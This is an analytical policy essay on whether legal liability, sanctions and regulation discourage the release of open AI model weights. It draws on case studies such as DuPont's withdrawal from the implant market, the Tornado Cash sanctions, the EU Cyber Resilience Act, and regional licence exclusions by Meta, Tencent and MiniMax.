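Weights differ from source code because nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of decimals. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. An article in Lawfare argues instead that language models are models of human expression and deserve the strongest protection. Rozenshtein's argument seems closer to the reasoning in *Bernstein*, which depended on people using code to communicate. But researchers study and compare published weights, and a court might see publication as part of a scientific exchange.

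A licensing system could be unconstitutional even if weights alone are not speech. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but that restricting open releases would be a prior restraint. These positions may be consistent because a release usually includes code and a technical paper, which are easier to defend as speech. Vagle (2026) recommends in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system include First Amendment protections because the status of weights is unclear. In other prior-restraint cases, courts have required short deadlines and prompt review by a judge. The June process, with its private letter and no published standard, would be hard to defend if a court treated weights as speech.

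Sanctions could face a separate limit. The law that authorizes most sanctions bars the president from restricting trade in "informational materials", which might include downloadable weights. The Commerce Department's export powers come from a different statute without that limit, so officials could still try to use them if sanctions failed.

A constitutional right may be of little use to a developer if it takes years to enforce. Unless a judge quickly suspended an order, the model would be obsolete before the developer won. Bernstein waited four years for his appeal ruling, which is longer than Meta's Llama models had existed by December 2026.

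## What other fields show about legal risk and shared technology

In the early 1990s, lawsuits led large American chemical companies to stop supplying the makers of medical implants, and innovation in implants fell by about a third. This is the closest measured case to what critics of AI liability predict for open models. But elsewhere in medicine, liability seems to have encouraged innovation. When the United States sanctioned an open-source privacy tool in 2022, most lawful users left, and a substitute that screened out stolen money grew quickly.

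### Why DuPont stopped supplying implant makers

Pacemakers, heart valves and artificial joints contain common polymers, which implant makers bought from companies such as DuPont and Dow Chemical. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) cites an estimate that implants brought in only 0.005% as much revenue as the polymers' other uses, such as cars and textiles.

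Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in June 1990 after its implants began to break up inside patients. The patients then sued DuPont, which had the money to pay them. DuPont had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant and had earned a few thousand dollars in total. It faced 651 lawsuits in more than 40 states and won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost over $40 million.

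American law already protected suppliers of sound raw materials from most claims over products that specialist manufacturers made from them. DuPont won its cases because of this protection, but still had to pay to fight them. It stopped selling materials for any permanent implant, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. The implant makers' trade association commissioned the survey and had an interest in the result, but the withdrawals are well documented.

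Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why a supplier would leave instead of charging more. Suppose the most that any implant maker would pay for a unit of material is 1, and that a share 1 − p of them would buy at price p. If each sale exposes the supplier to an expected legal loss of l, its profit is

(p − l)(1 − p)

The supplier's most profitable price is (1 + l)/2, where l is the legal risk. As l rises, implant makers pay more and fewer of them can afford to develop new products. Once l reaches 1, no price is profitable and the supplier leaves. A developer that gives weights away can't raise its price, so it will stop publishing when the expected legal loss exceeds its indirect gains, such as wider use of its other products.

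### How the researchers isolated the effect

Implant patenting could have fallen after 1990 for reasons unrelated to suppliers. Galasso and Luo therefore compared it with patenting in other medical devices, using 46,645 patents applied for between 1985 and 1995. They sorted the patents into 2,696 narrow categories and classed a category as implants if at least 80% of its patents concerned them. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose well-known failures might have discouraged inventors directly.

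This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the gap between the two groups would have stayed the same without the lawsuits. From 1990, the other categories averaged 2.06 patents a year. Implant categories had previously averaged 0.52 fewer than the others, so their expected average was 1.54. They averaged 0.56 fewer than expected, a shortfall of 36%.

The researchers then tested several other explanations.

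| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Implant patenting was already falling behind | Compare the two groups year by year before 1990 | No significant difference |
| Companies moved their research to other devices | Leave out companies that patented in both groups | Fall of 0.46 patents a year instead of 0.56 |
| Patients wanted fewer implants | Compare numbers of hospital procedures | No significant fall |
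| Implant makers feared being sued themselves | Compare American companies with foreign ones | American patenting fell by 0.34 patents a year more |
| Companies patented less but still developed products | Count applications to sell the highest-risk devices | Fall of about 50% |

The comparison with foreign companies is the most persuasive test. Foreign implant makers faced the same American courts when they sold in the United States, but they could more easily buy from suppliers outside the country. If fear of lawsuits from their own customers had caused the whole fall, foreign companies should have cut back about as much as American ones did.

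The number of patents fell among both those that later inventors cited most and those they cited least, so the losses included valuable inventions. Polymer patenting did not fall, even at DuPont, so the companies that withdrew lost much less than their customers. Galasso and Luo estimate that the loss of these devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but the figure is rough and does not fully count injuries the devices might have caused.

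### What implants have in common with open weights

In both cases, many small companies depend on a few large ones that make a general-purpose input. Injured people have reason to sue the large company, because the small one may be bankrupt. DuPont's experience also weakens the argument that a careful developer need not fear a duty that a court would probably find it had met, because a supplier can win in court and still decide that the business was not worth the trouble.

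But DuPont gave up very little by leaving the implant market. Meta hopes that open weights will set technical standards and reduce its costs, so it would have to expect much larger legal losses, relative to its gains, before withdrawing. DuPont could also refuse implant makers while still supplying car companies. A developer that publishes weights can't choose its users this way, because anyone can download them. If it withdraws, it cuts off harmless users along with risky ones, and the loss to builders could be wider than the loss to implant makers.

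Substitutes are easier to find for model weights than for implant materials. Implant makers told Congress that many materials had no alternative supplier, and that switching was extremely expensive when one existed. Foreign suppliers also considered American implant makers riskier customers than foreign implant makers. A builder who loses access to new Llama models can download a Qwen model the same day, unless the government forbids it. The builder can also keep using the old Llama weights in the meantime, because weights aren't used up the way a stock of polymer is.

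The possible harm also differs, because a faulty implant injures the patient who receives it, whereas the harms in SB 1047 included cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage to people who had never used the model. A court judgment of that size could be more than twelve times DuPont's total legal bill. This gives developers more reason to fear liability, but it also strengthens the case for deterring some releases.

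### What the 1998 Act changed

Congress responded to the shortage with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. The act exempts suppliers of raw materials and components for implants from liability, as long as they take no part in designing, testing or making the implants and what they supply is not itself dangerous or defective. A supplier can ask a court to dismiss it from a case before it has spent years on its defence. According to a 2016 article that Galasso and Luo cite, suppliers had invoked the act in five cases and won them all.

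American implant patenting recovered to its earlier level, relative to other devices, four or five years after the act. It did not rise above that level, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than delayed. The evidence that the act caused the recovery is weaker than the evidence that the lawsuits caused the fall. Implant makers had also found new materials and offered suppliers better insurance, and the statistical difference between the periods before and after the act was marginal.

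The act is a good template for cases like Ramakrishnan's example of a university that fine-tunes a published model badly for medical diagnosis. Exempting the developer would leave the duty with the university, which knows far more about the product.

The comparison with DuPont fits catastrophic misuse less well. DuPont couldn't predict how its polymer would wear in each design of jaw joint, but an AI developer can test whether its own model is able to plan a cyberattack. In misuse cases, the complaint is that the input itself is dangerous, and the 1998 Act does not excuse that. A similar law for AI would have to define a dangerous model, and developers would again have to predict how a court would apply the definition.

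Exempting the supplier can also leave victims uncompensated if the product's maker is bankrupt. Congress dealt with this problem for vaccines in 1986 by limiting manufacturers' liability and setting up a fund that compensates injured people without requiring proof of fault.

### Liability that encouraged innovation

The implant study is unusual. Galasso and Luo knew of only two earlier large studies of liability and innovation, and both found that greater liability was associated with more innovation on average.

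One was their own 2017 study of medical malpractice, which found that patenting of medical devices fell significantly in American states after they passed laws reducing doctors' exposure to lawsuits. The likely reason is that doctors who can be sued want devices that prevent injuries. When lawsuits are less of a threat, doctors have less reason to pay for such devices, and inventors have less reason to develop them.

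The other, by Viscusi and Moore in 1993, covered large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Companies that spent more on liability insurance also spent a larger share of their revenue on research. This evidence is weaker because companies with new and complicated products may need more of both, even if neither causes the other.

Doctors could reduce the risk of a lawsuit by choosing safer devices, and leaving medicine would have meant giving up their careers. DuPont had no practical way to make its customers' implants safer, and it could leave the market at almost no cost. Liability is therefore more likely to improve open models if developers have affordable precautions that still work after publication, such as filtering dangerous material from the training data. If the only effective precaution is to withhold the weights, developers are more likely to do as DuPont did and stop supplying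 them.

The malpractice result also gives some support for regulating businesses that deploy models. A bank or hospital that is liable for its AI system's mistakes has reason to choose a well-tested base model, and a developer that wants its model to become a standard has reason to supply one. But malpractice claims concern one patient at a time, so insurers can estimate and cover that risk much more easily than the risk of a catastrophe.

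A newer study suggests that after lawsuits, companies may keep inventing but launch fewer products. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, matched lawsuits against leading medical-device companies with records of new products. After lawsuits over one type of device, both the sued companies and their competitors introduced fewer products of that type. Galasso and Luo found no decline in other types and no slowdown in patenting.

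An AI developer could respond in much the same way, by continuing to train models but publishing fewer weights. That would seriously hurt builders even if research continued. The narrowness of the effect is more reassuring, since it suggests that a lawsuit over, say, a model's medical advice need not discourage every kind of release. However, a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and a developer can't withhold the medical part of its weights and publish the rest.

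### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of programs that hide where cryptocurrency came from. Transactions on a blockchain such as Ethereum are public, so a person who pays from a known account reveals that account's whole transaction history. Tornado Cash lets many people deposit identical amounts into a shared pool and later withdraw them to new accounts, without revealing which deposit each withdrawal came from. Its developers made the main programs impossible to change, so nobody can switch them off.

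On August 8, 2022, the U.S. Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, saying it had been used to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. Dutch police arrested one of its developers in Amsterdam within days. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, removed the Tornado Cash code and the accounts of its main developers, according to EFF, which represented a professor who wanted to republish the code.

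The Treasury later explained that Americans could copy, discuss and teach the code "absent additional facts", but did not say what those facts might be. Forkast, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the code returned to GitHub in a form people could read but not edit. A federal judge eventually ruled that the sanctions covered transactions and did not forbid anyone to work on the code. By then, according to EFF, the takedown had essentially halted development.

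This part of the episode is relevant to model weights because the code survived, as published weights would, but people largely stopped improving it. A hosting company also went further than the law required, and Hugging Face could do the same if it were unsure which models it could legally host.

Three studies measured how use of Tornado Cash changed after sanctions. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) examined every deposit and withdrawal on three blockchains. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) focused on Ethereum, and *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) compared Tornado Cash with its competitors.

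| Measure | Change after the sanctions |
|---|---|
| Weekly transactions on each of three blockchains (Cristodaro and colleagues) | Down more than 90% within a month |
| Transaction volume on Ethereum (Brownworth and colleagues) | Down about 72% |
| Daily transactions, original version (Wu and Bear) | Down 97% |
| Daily transactions, all Ethereum privacy tools (Wu and Bear) | Down 48% |

The collapse began in the week of the announcement, so the sanctions are almost certainly its main cause. It is less clear that they caused the 48% fall across all privacy tools, because that figure compares two periods of several years without an unaffected group as a control, and cryptocurrency markets had crashed earlier in 2022.

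The studies disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that deposits returned to or exceeded their earlier levels in every Ethereum pool except the one for the largest amounts. Cristodaro and colleagues found that the Ethereum pools together lost more than two-thirds of their value within 18 months. The pool for the largest amounts may explain part of the difference.

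### Who left, and who came back

Much of the lawful activity on Tornado Cash moved elsewhere after the sanctions. Wu and Bear report that Railgun, a competitor that began checking deposits against lists of stolen funds in 2023, grew from 13% of Ethereum privacy transactions in 2022 to about 70% in 2025. They cite an estimate that around 70% of Tornado Cash's volume before the sanctions was lawful. After the sanctions, the share of its depositors whose money came from mainstream exchanges, which check customers' identities, fell from 14% to under 3%. Attackers still used Tornado Cash in 78% of security incidents on Ethereum up to mid-2025.

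The sanctions therefore drove away lawful users more effectively than criminals, but they also increased demand for a safer design. Something similar could happen with AI if lawful builders moved to models with better safeguards while criminals kept old copies of models with weaker safeguards.

The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, after an appeals court ruled that unchangeable programs were not property it could block. Cristodaro and colleagues mention a partial recovery in their summary, but their weekly figures to June 2025 show no rebound. Three months is a short time, and some legal risk remained. In August 2025, a jury convicted a co-founder of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

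The recovery was also slow because Tornado Cash hides people better when more people use it, so every departure made it less useful to everyone else. A language model works equally well however many people use it, so once a legal threat ended, builders could return to published weights more quickly than users returned to Tornado Cash, although new base models would still take months to train.

Sanctions are a much harsher threat than a duty of care, because they can send an ordinary user who has harmed nobody to prison. The size of the fall is therefore a poor estimate of how negligence law would affect AI developers.

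Clearer law did not always encourage activity, either. Brownworth and colleagues studied the specialised companies that assemble Ethereum transactions into blocks. Several large ones kept including Tornado Cash transactions while the law was in doubt, and began to refuse them only after a court upheld the sanctions in August 2023. This fits the theory that uncertainty can lead to either too much caution or too little.

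These studies are mostly about users, and evidence about developers is thinner. *Crypto-Asset Markets and SEC Enforcement Actions* counts new projects on Ethereum and links enforcement by the US securities regulator to a drop in that count. Some of those projects may have been frauds, which the regulator meant to stop.

*The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024) tracks 5,743 developers in Iran, where GitHub restricted its services from 2019 to 2021 because of American sanctions. About 34% stopped contributing, and almost 96% of those returned after GitHub obtained a licence to serve them. But the study included only people active in 2022, so it missed anyone who had left for good by then. Lost access to a service is also easier to reverse than a fear of prosecution.

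### The Cyber Resilience Act

In 2023, European open-source groups made a prediction much like the one about AI. The European Commission had proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022 to make companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU meet security standards and fix flaws. The draft exempted open-source software developed outside commercial activity, but open-source foundations feared that accepting donations or offering paid support would count as commercial.

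In April 2023 the Eclipse Foundation, the Open Source Initiative and other groups warned in an open letter that the act would have a chilling effect on open-source development. The Python Software Foundation, which distributes the Python programming language, said the potential costs could make it impossible to keep offering Python to Europeans. If it had stopped, this would have been a clear case of a supplier withdrawing something that thousands of companies build on.

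Legislators changed the text before they adopted it in 2024. People who contribute code to a project they do not control have no duties under the act. The act classes foundations that support software for commercial use as "open-source software stewards". They have light duties, such as having a security policy and cooperating with authorities, and regulators cannot fine them for breaking the act. Companies that sell products containing the software bear most of the responsibility and must check the open-source components they use.

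Python is still available in Europe, but this does not prove that the foundations exaggerated, because they were objecting to a draft that never became law. No one can yet measure the effect of the final act, since most of its duties apply only from December 2027. The episode shows that lawmakers can keep a security law while removing much of the risk to those who share the underlying technology.

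Many developers may know too little about the act for it to change their behaviour, though they could still break it unknowingly. In a Linux Foundation survey published in 2025, 62% of respondents had little or no familiarity with it. Large AI developers have lawyers who follow such legislation, so a vague AI law would probably influence them sooner than it would influence volunteers.

Experience with an older European law hints at what compliance might involve. *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance* (2024) combines a survey of 56 open-source developers with an analysis of 31,462 proposed code changes. The developers had negative views of the EU's privacy law, yet changes related to it involved more coding and reviewing than other changes. The study covers changes people made, so it cannot count projects they abandoned or never started.

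The steward category would suit a nonprofit such as Ai2 better than it would suit Meta, which can afford extensive testing and publishes weights for commercial reasons. Security flaws also differ from dangerous abilities because a foundation can publish a repair that most honest users will want to install, while a criminal with a dangerous model has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

### Measuring a chilling effect on weights

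Researchers could study an AI law much as Galasso and Luo studied implants. They would first compare how American releases of models covered by the law changed after it took effect with how American releases of smaller models changed. They would then subtract the same difference for foreign developers who were less exposed to the law.

Researchers can also compare neighbouring countries. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compares the daily work of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in Austria and France around the time Italy banned ChatGPT. Daily activity by thousands of people can reveal a change within days, but few companies train large open models and each publishes only a handful a year, so a change in their releases would take longer to detect.

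Suppose American developers would normally publish ten covered models a year. A fall as large as the one in implant patents would leave about six. But if releases occurred at random, averaging ten a year, about 13% of years would have six or fewer even with no effect from the law. Researchers would need several years of data to detect an effect, and by then the technology and the companies' business plans would have changed.

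Developers could also train models just small enough to escape the law. Covered releases would fall and smaller ones would rise, so comparing the two would make the law's effect on open models look larger than it was. Galasso and Luo faced the same problem with companies that moved their research from implants to other devices, and found that these moves could explain at most 17% of their result.

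The value of the missing releases is the hardest thing to measure. Galasso and Luo could use later citations to judge the value of patents, but nobody can cite or download a model that its developer never published. The best available evidence would be the developer's own safety tests. If withheld models had done no worse on those tests than published ones, fear of liability would be a more likely reason for withholding them than danger.

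## What AI developers have done when the law was unclear

When the law was unclear, several large developers kept publishing weights but limited who could use them, or disclosed less about how they had made the models. The legal risks they named mostly concerned privacy and copyright. There is much less evidence about how developers respond to legal duties to prevent catastrophes, because no American law as strict as SB 1047 has taken effect. Still, these cases are better evidence than companies' warnings to legislators, because a company that carries out a threat to withhold a model loses users.

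### Meta's exclusion of European developers

Meta released Llama 3.2 on September 25, 2024, according to its *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024). Some of the models were multimodal, meaning they could handle images as well as text. Meta's *Use Policy* withholds rights to the multimodal models from people who live in the European Union and companies based mainly there. The text-only models do not have this restriction. Durner reported in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that Hugging Face showed EU visitors a notice saying Meta had disallowed access.

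Meta put the same clause in its policy for Llama 4 in 2025. Every published Llama 4 model could process images, so this time the exclusion covered all of them.

The clause gives no reason for the exclusion. Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it would keep its coming multimodal models out of the EU because European regulation was unpredictable. Its main concern was how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applied to training on Europeans' data. Slator's *Llama 3.2 Launch* also attributes the exclusion to the GDPR.

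Meta did not exclude Britain, although British privacy law is nearly identical to the GDPR. The company told Axios that it saw less regulatory uncertainty there. If the strictness of the law had been the problem, Meta should have excluded both Britain and the EU. The difference in treatment is good evidence that uncertainty about enforcement can lead a large developer to withhold weights. But Meta was also pressing European regulators for clearer rules at the time, so the exclusion may have been partly a bargaining tactic.

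Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that the restriction still allows a company based outside the EU to build a product on the multimodal models and sell it to Europeans, even if staff in an EU office do the work. An American company with an office in Lyon could therefore build on Llama 4 there, while a startup based in Lyon could not. The clause did little to keep the models away from European users, so Meta was probably more worried about its own legal position than about harm to Europeans.

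### Tencent and MiniMax

Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, excluded more places from its licence for Hunyuan Image 3.0, an image generator released on September 28, 2025. The licence does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and it forbids licensees to use or display the model's output there (Tencent, 2025). Read literally, the licence would let a Canadian magazine print an image from the model in Canada but not in a British edition.

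Tencent gives no reason in the licence. The EU had its AI Act, and South Korea had passed a general AI law due to take effect in January 2026, but Britain had no comparable law. AI laws alone therefore do not explain the list. Copyright, privacy or a general wish to avoid unfamiliar courts could have contributed.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has explained itself much more fully. The licence for its video generator, H3, excludes the EU, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States, according to a clause quoted in Shinku's *People in the United States of America can't use this model*. MiniMax's *Q&A About License* attributes the American exclusion to a copyright lawsuit by major Hollywood studios, and the others to unsettled rules on AI-generated video.

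MiniMax still sells access to H3 everywhere. It says it restricted the weights because it can apply copyright measures and content filters on its own servers, but cannot make people apply them once they have the weights. This is the clearest example so far of what critics of AI safety laws predict, which is that unclear legal risk will lead developers to restrict weights while continuing to sell access.

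MiniMax says it considered waiting until the law was clear everywhere, but chose to publish immediately with regional limits. It describes the exclusions as "not yet" and invites people in the excluded places to apply for a licence. It promises to review each applicant's safeguards, but a person answering questions on the page told a user that applicants would get access automatically. If access is automatic, the application's main purpose may be to get a written promise from applicants, which MiniMax could later show a court. The form asked for a company name, which left hobbyists unsure whether they could apply.

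One user pointed out that people in the excluded countries can still download H3, and that only companies would comply with the exclusion. Regional exclusions are therefore likely to hurt startups more than they hurt people who already intend to break the law.

### Which exclusions lasted

Tencent dropped its geographical limits on Hy3, a language model with 295 billion weights. The April 2026 preview had them, according to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*. The full version came out on July 6 under Apache 2.0, as Willison (2026) notes in *tencent/Hy3*. That standard licence applies worldwide. On the page for Tencent's *Hy3*, European users thanked the company for listening to their feedback. Tencent is also working with a South Korean company, Cafe24, to offer the model there.

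European law had not become more lenient, and enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models was about to begin. Tencent seems to have decided that reaching more builders was worth the legal risk, at least for a language model.

Meta also became less cautious. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) records that the company put Muse Spark, its closed multimodal model, on the EU market on April 8, 2026, the day of its U.S. launch. In August, Meta published Muse Glimmer, also multimodal, under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer* (2026). When Meta announced Muse Spark Open in October, it mentioned no regional exclusion.

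| Model | Release | Places excluded | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, multimodal versions | September 2024 | EU | Unpredictable regulation |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | EU | None in the licence |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | September 2025 | EU, UK, South Korea | None in the licence |
| MiniMax H3 | 2026 | EU, UK, South Korea, US | Copyright lawsuit, unsettled rules on video |
| Hy3 | July 2026 | None | |
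| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | None | |

Greater legal certainty may partly explain why Meta dropped the exclusion. In May 2025, a month after Llama 4 came out, Ireland's privacy regulator allowed Meta to train on Europeans' public posts, and a German court refused to stop it. Meta also had a commercial reason, because it was trying to win back builders who had moved to Chinese models. European builders got a multimodal Meta model within two years of the first exclusion, and could use Alibaba's in the meantime.

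### Copyright and secrecy about training data

Copyright law poses two risks to developers. The first comes from copying protected works to train a model, and it is the same whether the developer publishes the weights or sells access. Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. This risk gives a developer little reason to withhold weights, but good reason not to disclose its training data. The second risk comes from what users generate, and a developer can use filters to reduce it only while it controls the model. MiniMax's concern about loss of control fits this second risk.

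AI developers disclose far less about their training data than they used to. *Economies of Open Intelligence* classifies popular models by what their developers reveal about this data, and weights the results by downloads.

| Training data | 2022 and earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Disclosed but unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
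| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

The share with no disclosure rose by 33 percentage points, while the middle row, which would include datasets that developers named but withdrew from public view, rose by less than one point. Developers therefore kept their datasets secret from the start far more often than they withdrew them.

These figures do not show that fear of lawsuits caused the fall. The researchers suggest that developers restrict access because models have become larger and more commercially valuable. The figures also depend on what people download, so they would fall if users moved from older models with public data to newer ones without it, even if no developer changed its policy.

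Meta's early models are a more direct example of a policy change. Meta's February 2023 paper on the first Llama listed the model's training data, including Books3, a large collection of pirated books. Authors who sued Meta that July used the list as evidence. When Meta published Llama 2 later that month, it said only that the data came from publicly available sources. Meta had probably made that decision before the lawsuit, but it could already see the legal risk because authors had begun suing OpenAI over similar books.

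The nonprofit EleutherAI led the creation of the Common Pile, a dataset of public-domain and openly licensed text. At the dataset's release in June 2025, EleutherAI said that lawsuits had hardly changed how companies obtained data but had made them much less open about it. It said researchers at some companies had told it that lawsuits were why they could not publish their work on data. This evidence is second-hand, and EleutherAI favours openness, but the researchers would know why their employers had refused.

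The Common Pile also shows the drawback of avoiding the risk altogether. EleutherAI and its partners used the dataset to train models with 7 billion weights, which performed about as well as the Llama 2 model of that size, by then almost two years old. For a developer that wanted to compete with the best open models, it would have been much cheaper to use riskier data without disclosing it.

Secrecy about training data harms most builders much less than losing the weights would, because they can still run and fine-tune the model. Researchers lose more, because they can no longer check whether a model was trained on a test's questions. This difficulty is part of the reason for the dispute over Qwen's mathematics scores.

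### How the responses differ

Fear of liability can therefore reduce openness without reducing the number of published models. The table lists the main responses to legal risk, with examples of each. Some of the examples also have commercial explanations.

| Response | Example | What builders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Meta kept Muse Wonder closed | The weights, though they may be able to rent access |
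| Regional exclusion | Hunyuan Image 3.0 | Lawful use in the excluded places |
| Restrictive licence | Kimi K3 | Some commercial uses |
| Removing abilities | Moonshot left material on cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data | Some useful skills |
| Secrecy about data | Llama 2 | The ability to inspect or reproduce the training |
| Relocation | Tencent requires disputes over its licence to go to court in Hong Kong | A convenient court |

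Restrictive licences are the weakest evidence of legal fear. Companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. Mistral's licence for the coding model Devstral 2 bars any company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Willison (2026) quotes both licences in *7 posts tagged "janky-licenses"*. These terms make large companies pay, but they do nothing to stop a small group of criminals. If Moonshot and Mistral had written them out of fear of catastrophic misuse, they would have restricted dangerous uses instead of setting revenue limits.

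Licences in general did not become much stricter either. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that licences permitting open use accounted for 54.1% of downloads in 2023 and 55.1% in 2025. Some developers make users accept conditions or share personal details before downloading, but this affected about 3.6% of downloads in 2025.

Examples of developers actually relocating are harder to find. Tencent's clause changes where lawsuits are heard, not where the company is based. It binds only people who accept the licence, so anyone else harmed by the model could still sue elsewhere. Companies may also choose where to train a model. Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain, but in 2025 it dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place there. A developer can thus reduce its legal exposure in one country without moving its headquarters or changing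 what it publishes.

MiniMax's conduct supports the critics' third claim, that legal risk can make publishing weights more costly than selling access. But their fourth claim is that developers would respond by withholding weights, and both MiniMax and Tencent still published theirs to much of the world. Milder responses like these would be less useful under a law like SB 1047. A developer could not escape a duty to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks by excluding Californians from its licence, because attackers ignore licences and can attack California from anywhere.

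### American releases before and after SB 53

California's disclosure law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The table lists prominent American open-weight releases from 2025 and from 2026 up to early December.

| Date | Developer | Model | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Google | Gemma 3 | Up to 27 billion weights |
| April 2025 | Meta | Llama 4 | Up to 400 billion weights |
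| August 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-oss | Its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 |
| August 2025 | xAI | Grok 2.5 | An older model the company had replaced |
| November 2025 | Ai2 | Olmo 3 | Training materials also public |
| December 2025 | Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Nano | About 30 billion weights |
| **January 1, 2026** | | | **SB 53 takes effect** |
| January 2026 | Arcee | Trinity Large | 400 billion weights |
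| March 2026 | Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Super | About 120 billion weights |
| April 2026 | Google | Gemma 4 | Fewer licence restrictions than Gemma 3 |
| August 2026 | Meta | Muse Glimmer | 30 billion weights |
| October 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion weights |
| December 2026 | Amazon | Ergo | Promoted as an alternative to Chinese models |

American companies continued to release open-weight models. There are six releases before the law and six after, and the largest came after it took effect. Some licence terms also became more generous. Google eased Gemma's, and in April 2026 NVIDIA (2026) issued a model licence that allows commercial use and distribution of derivatives. This is strong evidence against the broadest warning, that any state law on catastrophic risk would end American open-weight releases.

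These models are weak evidence about deterrence, because SB 53's duties probably did not apply to any of them. Training Olmo 3 and Trinity Large took just over 1% of the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Even Muse Spark Open would have needed roughly ten times as many tokens as Meta reported using for any Llama 4 model to reach the threshold. If American developers published no covered models in 2025, the number of covered models they published could not have fallen in 2026.

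A year without a covered release would not show that the law had stopped one. If developers normally published one such model a year on average, at random times, they would publish none in about 37% of years (e⁻¹), even with no law discouraging them.

SB 53 is also much milder than SB 1047, with smaller fines and no general duty of reasonable care. A company willing to release model weights under SB 53 could still have refused to under SB 1047.

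Competition from China grew over the same period and gave American companies a new reason to release model weights. Willison wrote in July 2025 that the best open-weight models now came from Chinese laboratories. A year later, Zuckerberg presented Meta's return to open weights as essential to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). A count of releases cannot separate the effects of competition and legal risk, because the total would still rise by one if competition led to three extra releases and legal risk prevented two.

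Developers knew the contents of SB 53 from September 2025, so they could have hurried a release or changed their plans before it took effect. In 2026 they also faced the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, the start of AI Act enforcement and New York's amended RAISE Act. A researcher who found a change in releases would struggle to tell which of these legal changes had caused it.

Finally, a list of releases leaves out every model whose weights a company decided not to publish. Some of these models are publicly known because the company sells access to them. Kitson reports, for example, that Meta kept Muse Wonder closed for "security" reasons. These could have included fear of liability, but Meta did not say so. A company might also train a smaller model than it had planned, or cancel an open version after meeting with its lawyers, without the public learning of it.

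### Forecasts and surveys

The predictions that Brooks and Andreessen Horowitz made about SB 1047 in 2024 are hard to score. Neither gave a probability or a date, and the bill never took effect because the governor vetoed it.

A pair of conditional forecasts would have been more useful. Forecasters could have estimated the chance that Meta would publish a model above the bill's threshold by the end of 2026, first if the bill became law and then if it did not. Estimates of 40% and 60%, for example, would have put the chance 20 percentage points lower if the bill became law. The bill might not have accounted for all of that difference, because a state willing to enact it might also have enacted other strict laws. After the veto, only the second forecast could have been checked.

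Surveys of developers would be quicker, but respondents who oppose a pending bill have reason to exaggerate how they would respond to it, because they know legislators may read the results. The implant suppliers' answers in the 1990s were more credible because DuPont and others had actually withdrawn. The most useful survey on open weights would ask developers' lawyers and engineers, in confidence, which releases their companies had already cancelled or delayed, and whether legal advice had changed the decision.

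By early December 2026, about two years after SB 1047 was vetoed, Meta, the developer at the centre of the dispute, had probably still not published a model large enough for the bill to have covered. The bill would therefore have prevented few if any of Meta's releases in that time, unless the threat of liability had also made the company more cautious about models below the threshold.
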